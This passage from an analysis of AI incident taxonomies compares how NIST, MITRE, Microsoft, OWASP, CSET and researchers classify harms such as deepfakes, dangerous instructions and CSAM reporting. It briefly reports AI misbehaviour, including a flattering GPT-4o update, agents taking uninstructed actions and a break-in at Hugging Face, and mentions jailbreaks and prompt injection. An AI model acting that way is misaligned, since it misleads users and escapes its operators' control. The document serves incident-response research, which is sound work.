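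The paper's figures support its explanation of the out-of-scope entries better than its description of them. Even if every AIAAIC incident was out of scope, at least 2,052 of the 2,394 out-of-scope entries must have come from the vulnerability databases. Most of the entries are therefore probably ordinary software flaws, so the 36% figure does not estimate how many AI harms lack a category.

Lambros and Wilson found that the scheme's labels also varied in precision, the proportion of incidents under a label that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical indexes that AI systems use to look up related text. All the hand checks of precision used records from the vulnerability databases, so precision on AIAAIC's news stories is unknown.

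Three categories were especially hard to tell apart: misinformation, "weaponized LLM abuse" (someone uses AI as a weapon) and "cross-modal safety bypass" (the attack goes through images, video or audio). A deepfake video that spreads a political lie fits all three. Lambros and Wilson conclude that neither models nor people can reliably separate these categories. But only one person made their answer key of 1,200 incidents, so they could not measure how often two people would agree. That person's first judgement, made before seeing the models' votes, differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time.

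Misinformation ranked second of the 20 categories by number of incidents, but 13th in a survey of about 29 practitioners. Lambros and Wilson suggest that practitioners may rank it low because many of these incidents involve harm produced by an AI system, not a vulnerability inside one. The same distinction leaves harmful outputs outside confidentiality, integrity and availability. The exact incident rank is unreliable, because some of these incidents could equally have gone under the other two overlapping labels and the precision of the labelling is unmeasured for many of them. Still, nobody could have noticed the disagreement between the two rankings if misinformation had been filed under "other".

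Abolishing the residual category would be a mistake. In a test separate from the three-model vote that produced the 2,394, Lambros and Wilson examined a different classifier, which never labels an incident "out of scope". It gave a specific category to every incident in the answer key, including the roughly 38% that belonged in none, and overfilled a few popular categories such as misinformation. A team that tracked only its share of "other" would see 0% from this classifier and might conclude that its categories fitted perfectly. Another model identified about half of the incidents that belonged in no category.

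### One checkbox for every kind of AI involvement

A more specific label than "other" can also merge different harms. The CyberTipline's reporting form for companies has a "Generative AI" checkbox. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports.

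Six months later, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had found the material in data it gathered to improve its AI models. Amazon had been scanning that data for matches with known abuse images, and it said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the half-year's AI-related reports involved no AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). After interviewing companies and NCMEC about the reporting form, Pfefferkorn attributed the mistake to its AI checkbox. NCMEC's technical documentation reserved the checkbox for files believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also ticked it for known abuse images in training data, for text prompts that asked for abuse material, and for known abuse images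 that users uploaded with a prompt. The mistake reached Congress, where a press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* story.

More checkboxes would not have been enough. A box for "found in training data" would have prevented the story about generated images, but it would have produced a false one about training data. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman in April that it had sent 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. When people checked them, 99.6% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the rest. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) describes an increase of at least fifteen-fold in AI-related reports. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, and Pfefferkorn's letter quotes the company on this "over-inclusive threshold".

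The correction then went too far the other way. In January an NCMEC official said that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had arrived in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were rare. NCMEC's annual report later counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a fuller breakdown:

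| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
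| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | More than 200,000 |

The 182,000 matches the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. Counting only users known to have generated or possessed the material would give 7,000, about 26 times smaller. Both counts are defensible because they measure slightly different things, but nobody could have worked out either from the single checkbox.

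NCMEC has also revised its total of AI-related reports for the year. An earlier version of the same page listed 1.5 million reports, including Amazon's 1.1 million, and the later version lists "more than 400,000". The revised total is still about six times the 2024 figure, but about half of those reports remain unsorted, so it is hard to tell which kind of abuse grew most.

Even a precise category is of little use if the people who file reports don't apply it. Companies have been able to flag individual images and videos as AI-generated since October 2023. By the end of 2025 they had flagged just over 11,000, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000. Some companies may not have known that the files were AI-generated, particularly if they reported them automatically and nobody viewed them.

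## Should the security categories be stretched, extended or joined by a second scheme?

A security team that wants to stop filing AI harms under "other" has three options. It could stretch its existing categories, classing a harmful output as a loss of integrity and misuse as a breach of the acceptable use policy. It could extend the list with a fourth heading beside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Or it could leave the security categories alone and record harm to people in a separate scheme.

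Few practitioners want to replace the incident response process. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, includes an abstract by Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. He argues that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros, who helps lead OWASP's list of AI risks, rejects both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that teams should start over. Both were speaking about attacks on AI systems. A team can keep its process and still change the labels it assigns, so neither argument settles which labels to use.

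### Calling a bad answer an integrity failure

FISMA ties integrity to improper modification or destruction, so stretching the category looks forced. Broader definitions make it easier. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) uses the one in ISO/IEC 27000, an international standard for information security vocabulary, which defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". A chatbot that invents a drug dose has given inaccurate information whether or not anyone tampered with it. The paper also cites a six-property definition of security from the same standard, which adds accountability, authenticity and reliability. Reliability might cover the flattering GPT-4o update.

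Accuracy is the wrong test for dangerous instructions, though. A poison recipe is most dangerous when it is accurate and complete, and such a recipe would pass the ISO test.

In NIST's terminology for attacks on AI, "integrity" has yet another meaning, stretched to cover outputs that an attacker causes. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker violates integrity by forcing a generative system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that serves the attacker. Their index lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity. This meaning could cover the poison recipe, since the provider intended the model to refuse. But it requires an attacker, and their taxonomy leaves out flaws that arise without one, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

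Dropping the tampering condition would give staff far more incidents to check. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 200 bad answers in a month, two of them because an outsider had altered the model's instructions. Under the narrow meaning, only those two are integrity incidents, and staff know to look for an intruder, restore the instructions and change who can edit them. If the wide meaning applied, staff would have to check all 200 for tampering. At, say, three hours each, that would take 600 hours, and they would probably stop checking. The company could split integrity failures into "tampered" and "not tampered", but that amounts to adding a category.

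The wide meaning could also trigger unintended reporting duties. Under a literal reading of the rule, US civilian agencies would then have one hour to report every wrong answer from their public chatbots, unless they relied on the statute's condition that the event happened "without lawful authority".

Stretching the acceptable use policy works only when a user broke a rule, so it wouldn't cover the GPT-4o update. It would also put AI misuse into the federal "improper usage" class, which is already so large that no one would notice a few dozen chats about bombs in its total.

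### Older schemes that already went further

Security teams had categories for harmful content long before chatbots. The eCSIRT.net scheme, from 2003, has an "abusive content" class. In Stikvoort's adaptation, this class covers spam, harmful speech (such as stalking, racism and threats against individuals), and sexual or violent material, including child abuse images. Stikvoort changed the label "harassment" to "harmful speech" because the new term also covers discrimination and defamation. The descriptions apply whether a person or a program produced the content.

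The sexualised images and the posts about "white genocide" that Grok produced would fit this class reasonably well, but dangerous instructions and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions have no obvious place in it.

The class is also very broad. Stikvoort strongly advises organisations to exchange only the main categories and to treat the finer ones as examples. A team that follows this advice would report spam and child abuse images to its partners under the same label. The *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports the advice for malware, because it had become hard to tell a virus from a worm or a trojan. The finer labels matter more for abusive content, because spam and child abuse images need different responses. ENISA found the main categories still current after 15 years and reported that many European response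 teams used them, so a class for harmful content can survive in ordinary security work.

The American security researcher Donn Parker took another route in the 1998 book *Fighting Computer Crime*, adding three properties to the usual three:

- **Possession or control.** Someone who steals an encrypted backup tape may never read it, but the owner has lost control of it.
- **Authenticity.** A forged letter isn't authentic even if nobody has altered a word since the forger wrote it.
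- **Utility.** An owner who loses the key to an encrypted file still has the file, but can't use it.

Loss of control comes closest to describing what happened to the people in the Grok pictures, but it's still a stretch, because Parker was concerned with control over information that somebody holds, and nobody held the fabricated bodies before Grok made them. Authenticity is also an imperfect fit. Grok posted many of the images publicly in reply to requests for them, so viewers could often see that they were fake, but the images were still degrading. A working poison recipe is both authentic and useful, so it violates neither authenticity nor utility. Parker's six properties describe what can go wrong for someone who owns or relies on information, and the person who drinks the poison may have had no connection to the information.

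Version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, deals with injury directly. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released it in 2023. Assessors mark its optional Safety metric "present" if exploiting the flaw could predictably cause serious injury or death, and "negligible" if the worst result would be minor injuries. This metric doesn't change the score. Separately, an organisation that uses the flawed product can select "safety" as the most serious level of damage to the integrity or availability of connected systems, which can raise the flaw's score for that organisation.

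The CVSS metric for physical injury works well for a flaw in an insulin pump, where an attacker who alters the settings could kill a patient. It is less useful for chatbots, because CVSS rates flaws, not incidents, and the metric is about injury to a person after someone exploits a flaw. It doesn't cover humiliation or a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, and a user who gets dangerous advice just by asking may not have exploited anything. The metric does show that security specialists were willing to record harm to people alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

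### Adding misuse as a fourth heading

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev et al., March 2025) extends the list for generative AI, adding misuse enablement to availability, integrity and privacy as an attacker's possible goals. According to a Cisco blog post, the previous edition already had "misuse violations" as an additional category for generative AI.

An attack counts as misuse enablement only when someone deliberately bypasses technical restrictions, such as the hidden instructions a provider gives a model or the training that teaches it to refuse. The category provides a label for jailbreaks that don't damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the provider's engineers can see from the label that a safeguard failed.

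Requiring that someone circumvented a restriction excludes many incidents. A person who asks a plain question and receives a dangerous answer has circumvented nothing. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the Las Vegas bomber's chats suggests a jailbreak. One of the Grok images would count if the user had deliberately bypassed a safeguard to get it, but an identical image would not count if Grok had produced it at the first ordinary request.

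A model with weak safeguards gives its users little to circumvent, so its provider may, perversely, record less misuse enablement than a careful competitor. McGregor's rule avoids part of this problem, because a request that the model should have refused counts even if the user didn't use a trick. NIST's narrower category requires the user to circumvent a technical restriction, so breaking a ban that exists only in the terms of service wouldn't count.

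Vassilev and colleagues also chose not to specify the purpose of the misuse. They reason that people often use the same techniques against different models and for different purposes, so researchers can classify the techniques "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse". That makes sense for studying attacks, since the same role-playing prompt might get a model to write malware or explain how to make a poison.

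Misuse enablement describes an attacker's aim, so even a complete record of it wouldn't show who was hurt, or whether anyone was. An incident team needs that detail to choose a response. The category probably covers both the attackers who told Claude that they were doing defensive security tests and someone who gets a fake nude past an image filter. The organisations under attack in the Claude case needed a warning about intruders, while the person in the picture needs the image taken down.

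### Recording attacks and harms separately

At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon separated attacks on AI from AI-induced incidents. Their examples of misuse include help making a bioweapon and a state using several accounts to run cyber operations. For malfunction, they list hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), encouragement of delusions or self-harm, and failures in critical infrastructure.

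NIST planned one workstream to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and a separate one to produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction. NIST said the workshop was meant to highlight incident types "beyond cybersecurity", and the workshop's breakout groups were divided the same way.

The slides define AI-induced incidents in two ways. The outline of the categories counts only harm that results from something other than a compromise of security properties. The working definition has no such exclusion and covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Grok's "white genocide" posts, for example, began with an integrity failure, so they could be an AI-induced incident under the working definition but not under the outline.

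Here is how several incidents fare under the different schemes:

| Incident | Security property lost | Misuse enablement? | NIST's workshop categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model | Confidentiality | No | Attack on AI |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get poison instructions | None | Yes | Unclear, since the prompt is an attack and the answer may assist a crime |
| A user gets the same instructions by asking plainly | None | No | AI-induced, if harm follows |
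| Someone edits Grok's prompt and it posts a conspiracy theory | Integrity | No | Attack on AI, and possibly AI-induced too |
| An OpenAI update makes GPT-4o flatter its users | None | No | AI-induced, if harm follows |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails | Depends on what the victims lose | Only if the criminal bypassed a safeguard | AI-induced, if harm follows |

The condition "if harm follows" is another weakness. An imminent threat can count as a security incident, but the working definition of an AI-induced incident requires that the system "caused harm". A chatbot that gives a workable poison recipe to someone who never uses it might therefore not count. Raunak and Cihon also say that the harms may be limited to areas such as national security and public safety. NIST could reasonably prioritize those areas in its own work, but a company that did the same might leave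 out the Grok images.

Google's crisis team groups incidents differently. The AI group in Kumakaw's three-way scheme covers both incidents "on AI", such as a hallucination, and incidents "via AI", such as misinformation made with an image model. Kumakaw puts prompt injection in the "AI-connected" group, which is for cyberattacks that AI multiplies, whereas Raunak and Cihon class it as an attack on AI. Automated phishing is also "AI-connected" at Google, but NIST's categories would class it as misuse. Someone would have to reclassify these incidents before the two organisations could pool their counts.

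Bieringer and colleagues also want a separate taxonomy, but for AI security rather than for harm. They argue that neither ordinary security schemes nor general AI incident reports capture what investigators need to know about an attack on an AI system. Public catalogues of software flaws depend on people being able to share details of the software, but a company may treat its model as a trade secret. They add that the weaknesses of AI are often well known, but evidence of how attackers exploit them is missing. In June 2024, they surveyed nine existing collections and found that most mixed attacks with other kinds of incident. The only one they considered focused on AI security held just 32 incidents.

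Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 12 industry experts and used their answers to design a form with more than 25 questions. The form covers the AI system, the attacker's intent and method, the defences in place, and the consequences. Three of the researchers then tried it on incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed, but not in fields such as the type of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. The team concluded that people filling in the form would need guidelines.

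They define an AI security incident as one that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of human rights or damage to property. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice while working normally doesn't qualify, and they exclude the use of AI to attack other systems as a different subject. The harm requirement is hard to reconcile with their aim of covering weaknesses that testers find before any attack, since those weaknesses haven't yet led to harm.

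Bieringer and colleagues concede that people could instead extend the existing systems for reporting general AI incidents to cover security. Their case for separation is strongest for technical details such as the attacker's access to the model, which would be irrelevant in a record of the GPT-4o update. It's weaker for the consequences, because people can suffer the same injuries with or without an attacker.

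### NIST's work since the workshop

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and so compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It also defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The workshop's working definition of AI-induced incidents had no provision for near misses.

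A control incident is a much narrower category than an AI-induced incident. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted on a web page, its actions count as instructed, so they aren't treated as the primary cause of a control incident. The Grok images probably fall outside the category too, because users asked for them. The flattering version of GPT-4o probably does as well, because it was talking to people, not acting as an agent that overstepped its task. The guidance covers part of the malfunction category and leaves most misuse to other work.

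On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that has replaced "AI" in these recent NIST documents.) The announcement keeps the division between attacks on these systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Its list of future work includes an update to the incident response guide, SP 800-61, and new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

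A week later Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to their taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. So NIST is developing its taxonomy of attacks and its guidance on AI incidents in parallel, and a response team may end up using both.

### Incidents that belong in both schemes

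A separate scheme for harm is the most promising option, because it can describe a poison recipe or an encouraged delusion without changing what integrity means. However, it could leave each team with only part of the record when an incident involves both a security failure and harm. In the case of Grok's edited prompt, a security team could repair the prompt and close the case without considering the people who saw the posts. Another team could deal with the posts as offensive content and never learn that somebody had tampered with the system.

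NIST, NSA and CISA treat the categories as roles. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The same event can be both, but the two types are "not coextensive" because an agent might make an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits both categories, with OpenAI's agents as the source and Hugging Face's systems as the target.

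Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents overlap more than that example suggests. The full legal definition of an incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, includes violations of security policies, and that part doesn't require a target. An agent that breaks its operator's security policy has therefore arguably caused a cybersecurity incident, even if it damages no system. Many control incidents would then also be cybersecurity incidents. A team should let people put an incident in both categories rather than abandon the new one.

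Another option is an extra group like Google's, which keeps some mixed incidents together. But Google's group is meant for cyberattacks that AI makes worse, and Grok's edited prompt is closer to the reverse, a security failure that made an AI system's output worse. Adding a group for every mixture would take an unmanageable 105 groups (7 × 15), because three security properties can occur in seven combinations and four kinds of harm in 15. Two separate fields would need only seven labels in total, provided a team can tick more than one in each.

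Bieringer and colleagues argue for a taxonomy of their own, but their form already has separate questions about the harm and about the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A team could use the same layout for incidents with no attacker and leave the security question blank.

European response teams have some experience using two schemes together. ENISA describes one taxonomy for technical teams and another for their work with the police, and recommends a mapping between them so that each group can keep its own. This mapping is fairly easy because the police version descends from the eCSIRT.net scheme. "Integrity failure" can't be mapped to a kind of harm in the same way, so someone has to look at the output and record the harm separately.

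For Stikvoort, whether an incident gets one label or several depends on each team's tracking system. He calls allowing several "theoretically the best approach", but it can muddle the statistics, because one incident may appear in more than one total. If the system allows only one, the analyst has to pick the most significant. For Grok's edited prompt, that would mean choosing whether to label the tampering or the posts.

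## Which harm categories have been proposed, and how do they differ?

A team that records harm separately needs a list of harms, and companies, security groups and universities have published several. Some sort harms by what the AI system produced, others by how an attacker worked or who was harmed. A fake nude of a classmate could correctly be labelled "sexual content" on one list, "malicious use" on another and "sexualisation" on a third.

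### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft offers its four additional categories to any team that responds to AI incidents: content safety violations, model manipulation, training data exposure and natural-language-enabled misuse. It doesn't define them, and they mix causes with harms. A content safety violation is a kind of output, and training data exposure is a loss. Model manipulation is an attack on a system, and misuse through natural language is a way of using one. If someone tampered with a shop's chatbot so that it insulted customers of one religion, one analyst could correctly file the incident as model manipulation and another as a content safety violation.

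The four categories would also do little to distinguish among reports labeled "other". In the invented month with 40 such reports, the 36 about targeted content, dangerous instructions and self-harm would probably all become content safety violations, and the remaining 4 would be misuse. That split recovers only 0.47 of the 1.85 bits of information that the label "other" loses per report. If analysts counted dangerous instructions as misuse, the split would be 24 to 16 and would recover 0.97 bits, but a suicide threat would still have the same label as a racist joke.

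Microsoft has a finer list for another purpose. *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, which Microsoft calls a "bug bar", sets out how its security response centre sorts problems that people report in its AI products. The first part covers security flaws and rates their severity. The second covers content, which Microsoft classes only as in or out of scope for investigation. It has eleven categories:

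- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) content
- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- inciting violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

CBRN content must relate to harmful use and demonstrate "information not readily available publicly". The "malicious uses" category is broader, covering content or capabilities that "significantly reduce the effort, expertise, or resources required" for harmful, unlawful or unethical activities. Its definition applies "particularly" to information or tools that are hard to find, so public availability is a matter of degree. A nerve agent recipe from a library book would fall outside the CBRN definition, but it might still count as a malicious use if a chatbot condensed a month of reading into an hour.

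The difference matters for the Las Vegas bombing. Under "malicious uses", OpenAI's defence that the information was already public wouldn't settle the question, because an investigator would also have to ask how much effort the chatbot had saved the bomber. This is the most useful definition of misuse through natural language on any of the lists, because it gives investigators something they can at least try to estimate instead of a general worry about untrained users.

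Other definitions in the bug bar leave gaps. Information integrity covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". A chatbot that invents a drug dose has no such intent, and no other category clearly fits. Hate speech has to concern a protected characteristic such as race or religion, so a fake bikini picture of a stranger doesn't qualify. The picture isn't very graphic either, so an analyst would have to argue that it depicts sexual exploitation.

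The response centre doesn't accept reports of child abuse material, but its category for them is still useful because it directs people to Microsoft's other reporting channels.

Neither list has a category for an AI agent that does damage without anyone telling it to. Microsoft has a separate taxonomy for agents, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven kinds of failure to it after a year of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The additions include supply chain compromise and "goal hijacking". Both describe how an agent goes wrong, so a response team would still need to record what the agent damaged.

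### Lists built around attacks

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and security teams use both to describe what an attacker did. Most of ATLAS covers attack methods. One part, Impact, covers their results, mainly damage to the victim's own systems and data.

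Harm to other people comes under a technique that MITRE's *External Harms* defines as abusing access to a system to cause harm outside it. The July 2026 release of ATLAS divides this into five kinds:

- Financial harm is a loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay.
- Reputational harm is a loss of public trust in an organisation.
- Societal harm reaches the general public or a vulnerable group. MITRE's example is children exposed to vulgar content.
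- User harm falls on individual victims of the attack.
- AI intellectual property theft covers stolen models and training data.

MITRE defines financial and reputational harm by the type of loss, and societal and user harm by who suffers it. If a hijacked chatbot tricks a customer out of her savings, she has suffered both financial harm and user harm. A private person's ruined reputation counts as user harm, because MITRE reserves reputational harm for organisations.

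ATLAS also assumes an adversary, so it has no category for the flattering version of GPT-4o. A customer who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe is also hard to describe as an intruder abusing access to a victim's system. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers an attacker who uses an agent's tools to delete files, but not an agent that deletes the same files by mistake.

Two incident response guides from 2025 are meant to cover more than attacks. A panel of experts wrote OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI. Its opening cases include two in which harmful output was the main problem: an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that "goes rogue". OWASP uses criteria for each layer of the AI stack (the software and data that make up a system) to tell AI incidents from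 ordinary security incidents. Knowing the layer helps engineers find the fault but is little help in identifying the harm, since a fault in one layer could lead to a wrong air fare or a workable poison recipe.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, has two different lists of incident categories. The executive summary has four types: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse. The main text has five domains: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Harmful output is a performance failure in the first list, alongside gradual loss of accuracy, but a deployment incident in the second. Deepfakes appear only in the first list. Under the guide, responders use the second list for triage, so a team that follows it would have no obvious label for a deepfake.

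The five domains also lack a category for direct harmful requests that the model answers. "Jailbreaking" means getting round a safety measure, and "abuse generation" means that a harmless prompt triggers harmful output. If someone asks directly how to poison a neighbour and gets an answer, neither term applies. The user interaction domain includes using AI to write malware or phishing messages, but it lists no other crimes.

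The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader category for agent incidents than Microsoft or MITRE. "Rogue Agentic AI" covers any agent "taking unexpected actions", with or without an attacker. The example given is an agent that closes a curtain when the user types "thanks". This definition is very loose, since it puts the closed curtain and the break-in at Hugging Face in the same category.

### Lists built for research and databases

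Researchers who maintain public databases classify incidents afterwards, usually from news reports, and care more about consequences than containment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, wrote its AI Harm Framework for this kind of work. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), the framework requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity that was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

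CSET then sorts by the type of harm, such as injury to health, financial loss or a violation of human rights. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The last distinction is valuable because it allows CSET to include a poison recipe that nobody has used, which NIST's working definition might exclude.

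The AI Incident Database uses CSET's framework and several others. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of its records contain only basic facts, such as the date and the company involved, and that volunteers and researchers have filled in the harm fields inconsistently. Harm counts based on those fields therefore cover only a subset of the records, which may not be typical.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects AI risks described in other documents and classifies them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The other groups risks into 24 subdomains under seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures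 and limitations.

Sidhu and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as a list of harms, but one of its domains, "malicious actors and misuse", describes who causes the harm. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that reproduces the classification, puts *Financial and Economic Damage* in this domain, an entry that covers financial loss, fraud and market manipulation. If a pension fund lost money because of a model's error, that loss would presumably go in another domain. The repository was designed for risks, and Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether such lists can be adapted to events that have already happened.

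*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes nine domains for staff who have to estimate what AI risks could cost a company. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents in a sample from the AI Incident Database fitted one of them, with 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs. But full coverage is a weak test of a taxonomy. The misuse domain includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unapproved use of AI, and almost anything would fit a category that broad. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, since its methods section gives unreliable outputs and biases, not misuse, as the most common failures.

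### What 499 reported incidents contained

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on which categories people would need. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, the database of AI controversies, and selected by hand the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They started from earlier lists of harms and failures and revised them as they read the incidents.

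For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The result was 41 harms in 12 categories:

| Harm category | Incidents | Most common harm in the category |
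|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
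| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks, and exclusion of people from decisions about their data (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution, and excessive energy use (1 each) |

The counts add up to more than 499 because an incident could have two harms. "Overburdened ecosystems" was the only harm the researchers hadn't found in earlier lists. Their example is magazines that closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors.

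Several rows cover much the same act. When malicious use led to autonomy, political, psychological or financial harm, the incident usually involved a deepfake, such as one of a chief executive asking for a bank transfer, a politician saying something he never said, or a woman in pornography she never made. Sorting by the final harm suits a study of consequences, but a response team would begin all three cases by trying to get the fake taken down and warning the person in it, so it could reasonably put them in one category at first.

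Li and colleagues listed causes separately as 14 "failure modes", which avoids the confusion in Microsoft's four categories. Problems with how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. The most common of these problems was malicious use, with 198 incidents, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use, with 80. Problematic data collection contributed to 86 incidents and hallucination to 56.

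Adversarial prompting succeeded in 19 incidents and a guardrail failed in 13, for a total of at most 32 incidents, or about 6%. A category like NIST's misuse enablement, which requires someone to get round a restriction, would therefore probably miss most of the harm in these databases. News reports often omit how a person got an output, so the true share could be higher. But many deepfakes can be made without getting round a restriction. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind a fake nude, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without a provider's filters.

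Most incidents hurt people who weren't using the AI system, and autonomy harms did so in all but one case. Li and colleagues contrast this with an analysis of 639 AI incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, who found that most harmed the person using the system and were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a loan algorithm mainly affects the applicant while a deepfake mainly affects the person depicted. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to label their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

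These figures are better evidence of which harms exist than of how common they are, because journalists like to cover deepfakes and companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own tests. Where a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they labelled the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

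Self-harm appears in only one of the 499 incidents. The researchers collected them before most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, so dropping the category because of this count would be a serious mistake.

### Five kinds of incident compared

The table shows whether seven lists cover each of five kinds of incident. "Partly" means the incident fits only a broader category or only under some conditions. The entries for the Coalition for Secure AI refer to the five domains it recommends for triage.

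| List | Dangerous instructions | Targeted content | Natural-language misuse | Self-harm | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, four categories | Partly: content safety violations | Partly: content safety violations | Yes | Partly: content safety violations | Partly: if manipulation or misuse caused them |
| Microsoft, eleven categories | Yes: CBRN, malicious uses | Partly: hate speech, some sexual content | Partly: malicious uses | Yes | Partly: if they serve a malicious use |
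| MITRE, external harms and agent techniques | No | Partly: user or societal harm | Partly: only as an attack | Partly: user harm | Partly: if an attacker directs them |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Partly: after a jailbreak or a harmless prompt | Partly: abuse generation | Partly: malware and phishing | No | Yes: Rogue Agentic AI |
| CSET | Partly: by the resulting harm | Partly: by the resulting harm | No | Partly: physical health | Partly: by the resulting harm |
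| MIT domains | Partly: malicious actors and misuse | Partly: discrimination and toxicity | Partly: malicious actors and misuse | Partly: depends on the cause | Partly: AI system safety |
| Li and colleagues | Partly: by the resulting harm | Yes: several harms | Partly: malicious use, as a failure mode | Yes | Partly: by the resulting harm |

No list has a clear place for all five, and the five differ in kind. Dangerous instructions and targeted content are outputs, self-harm is a result, and misuse through natural language is a method. Putting them all in one list would mix these kinds, which is also the fault in Microsoft's four categories.

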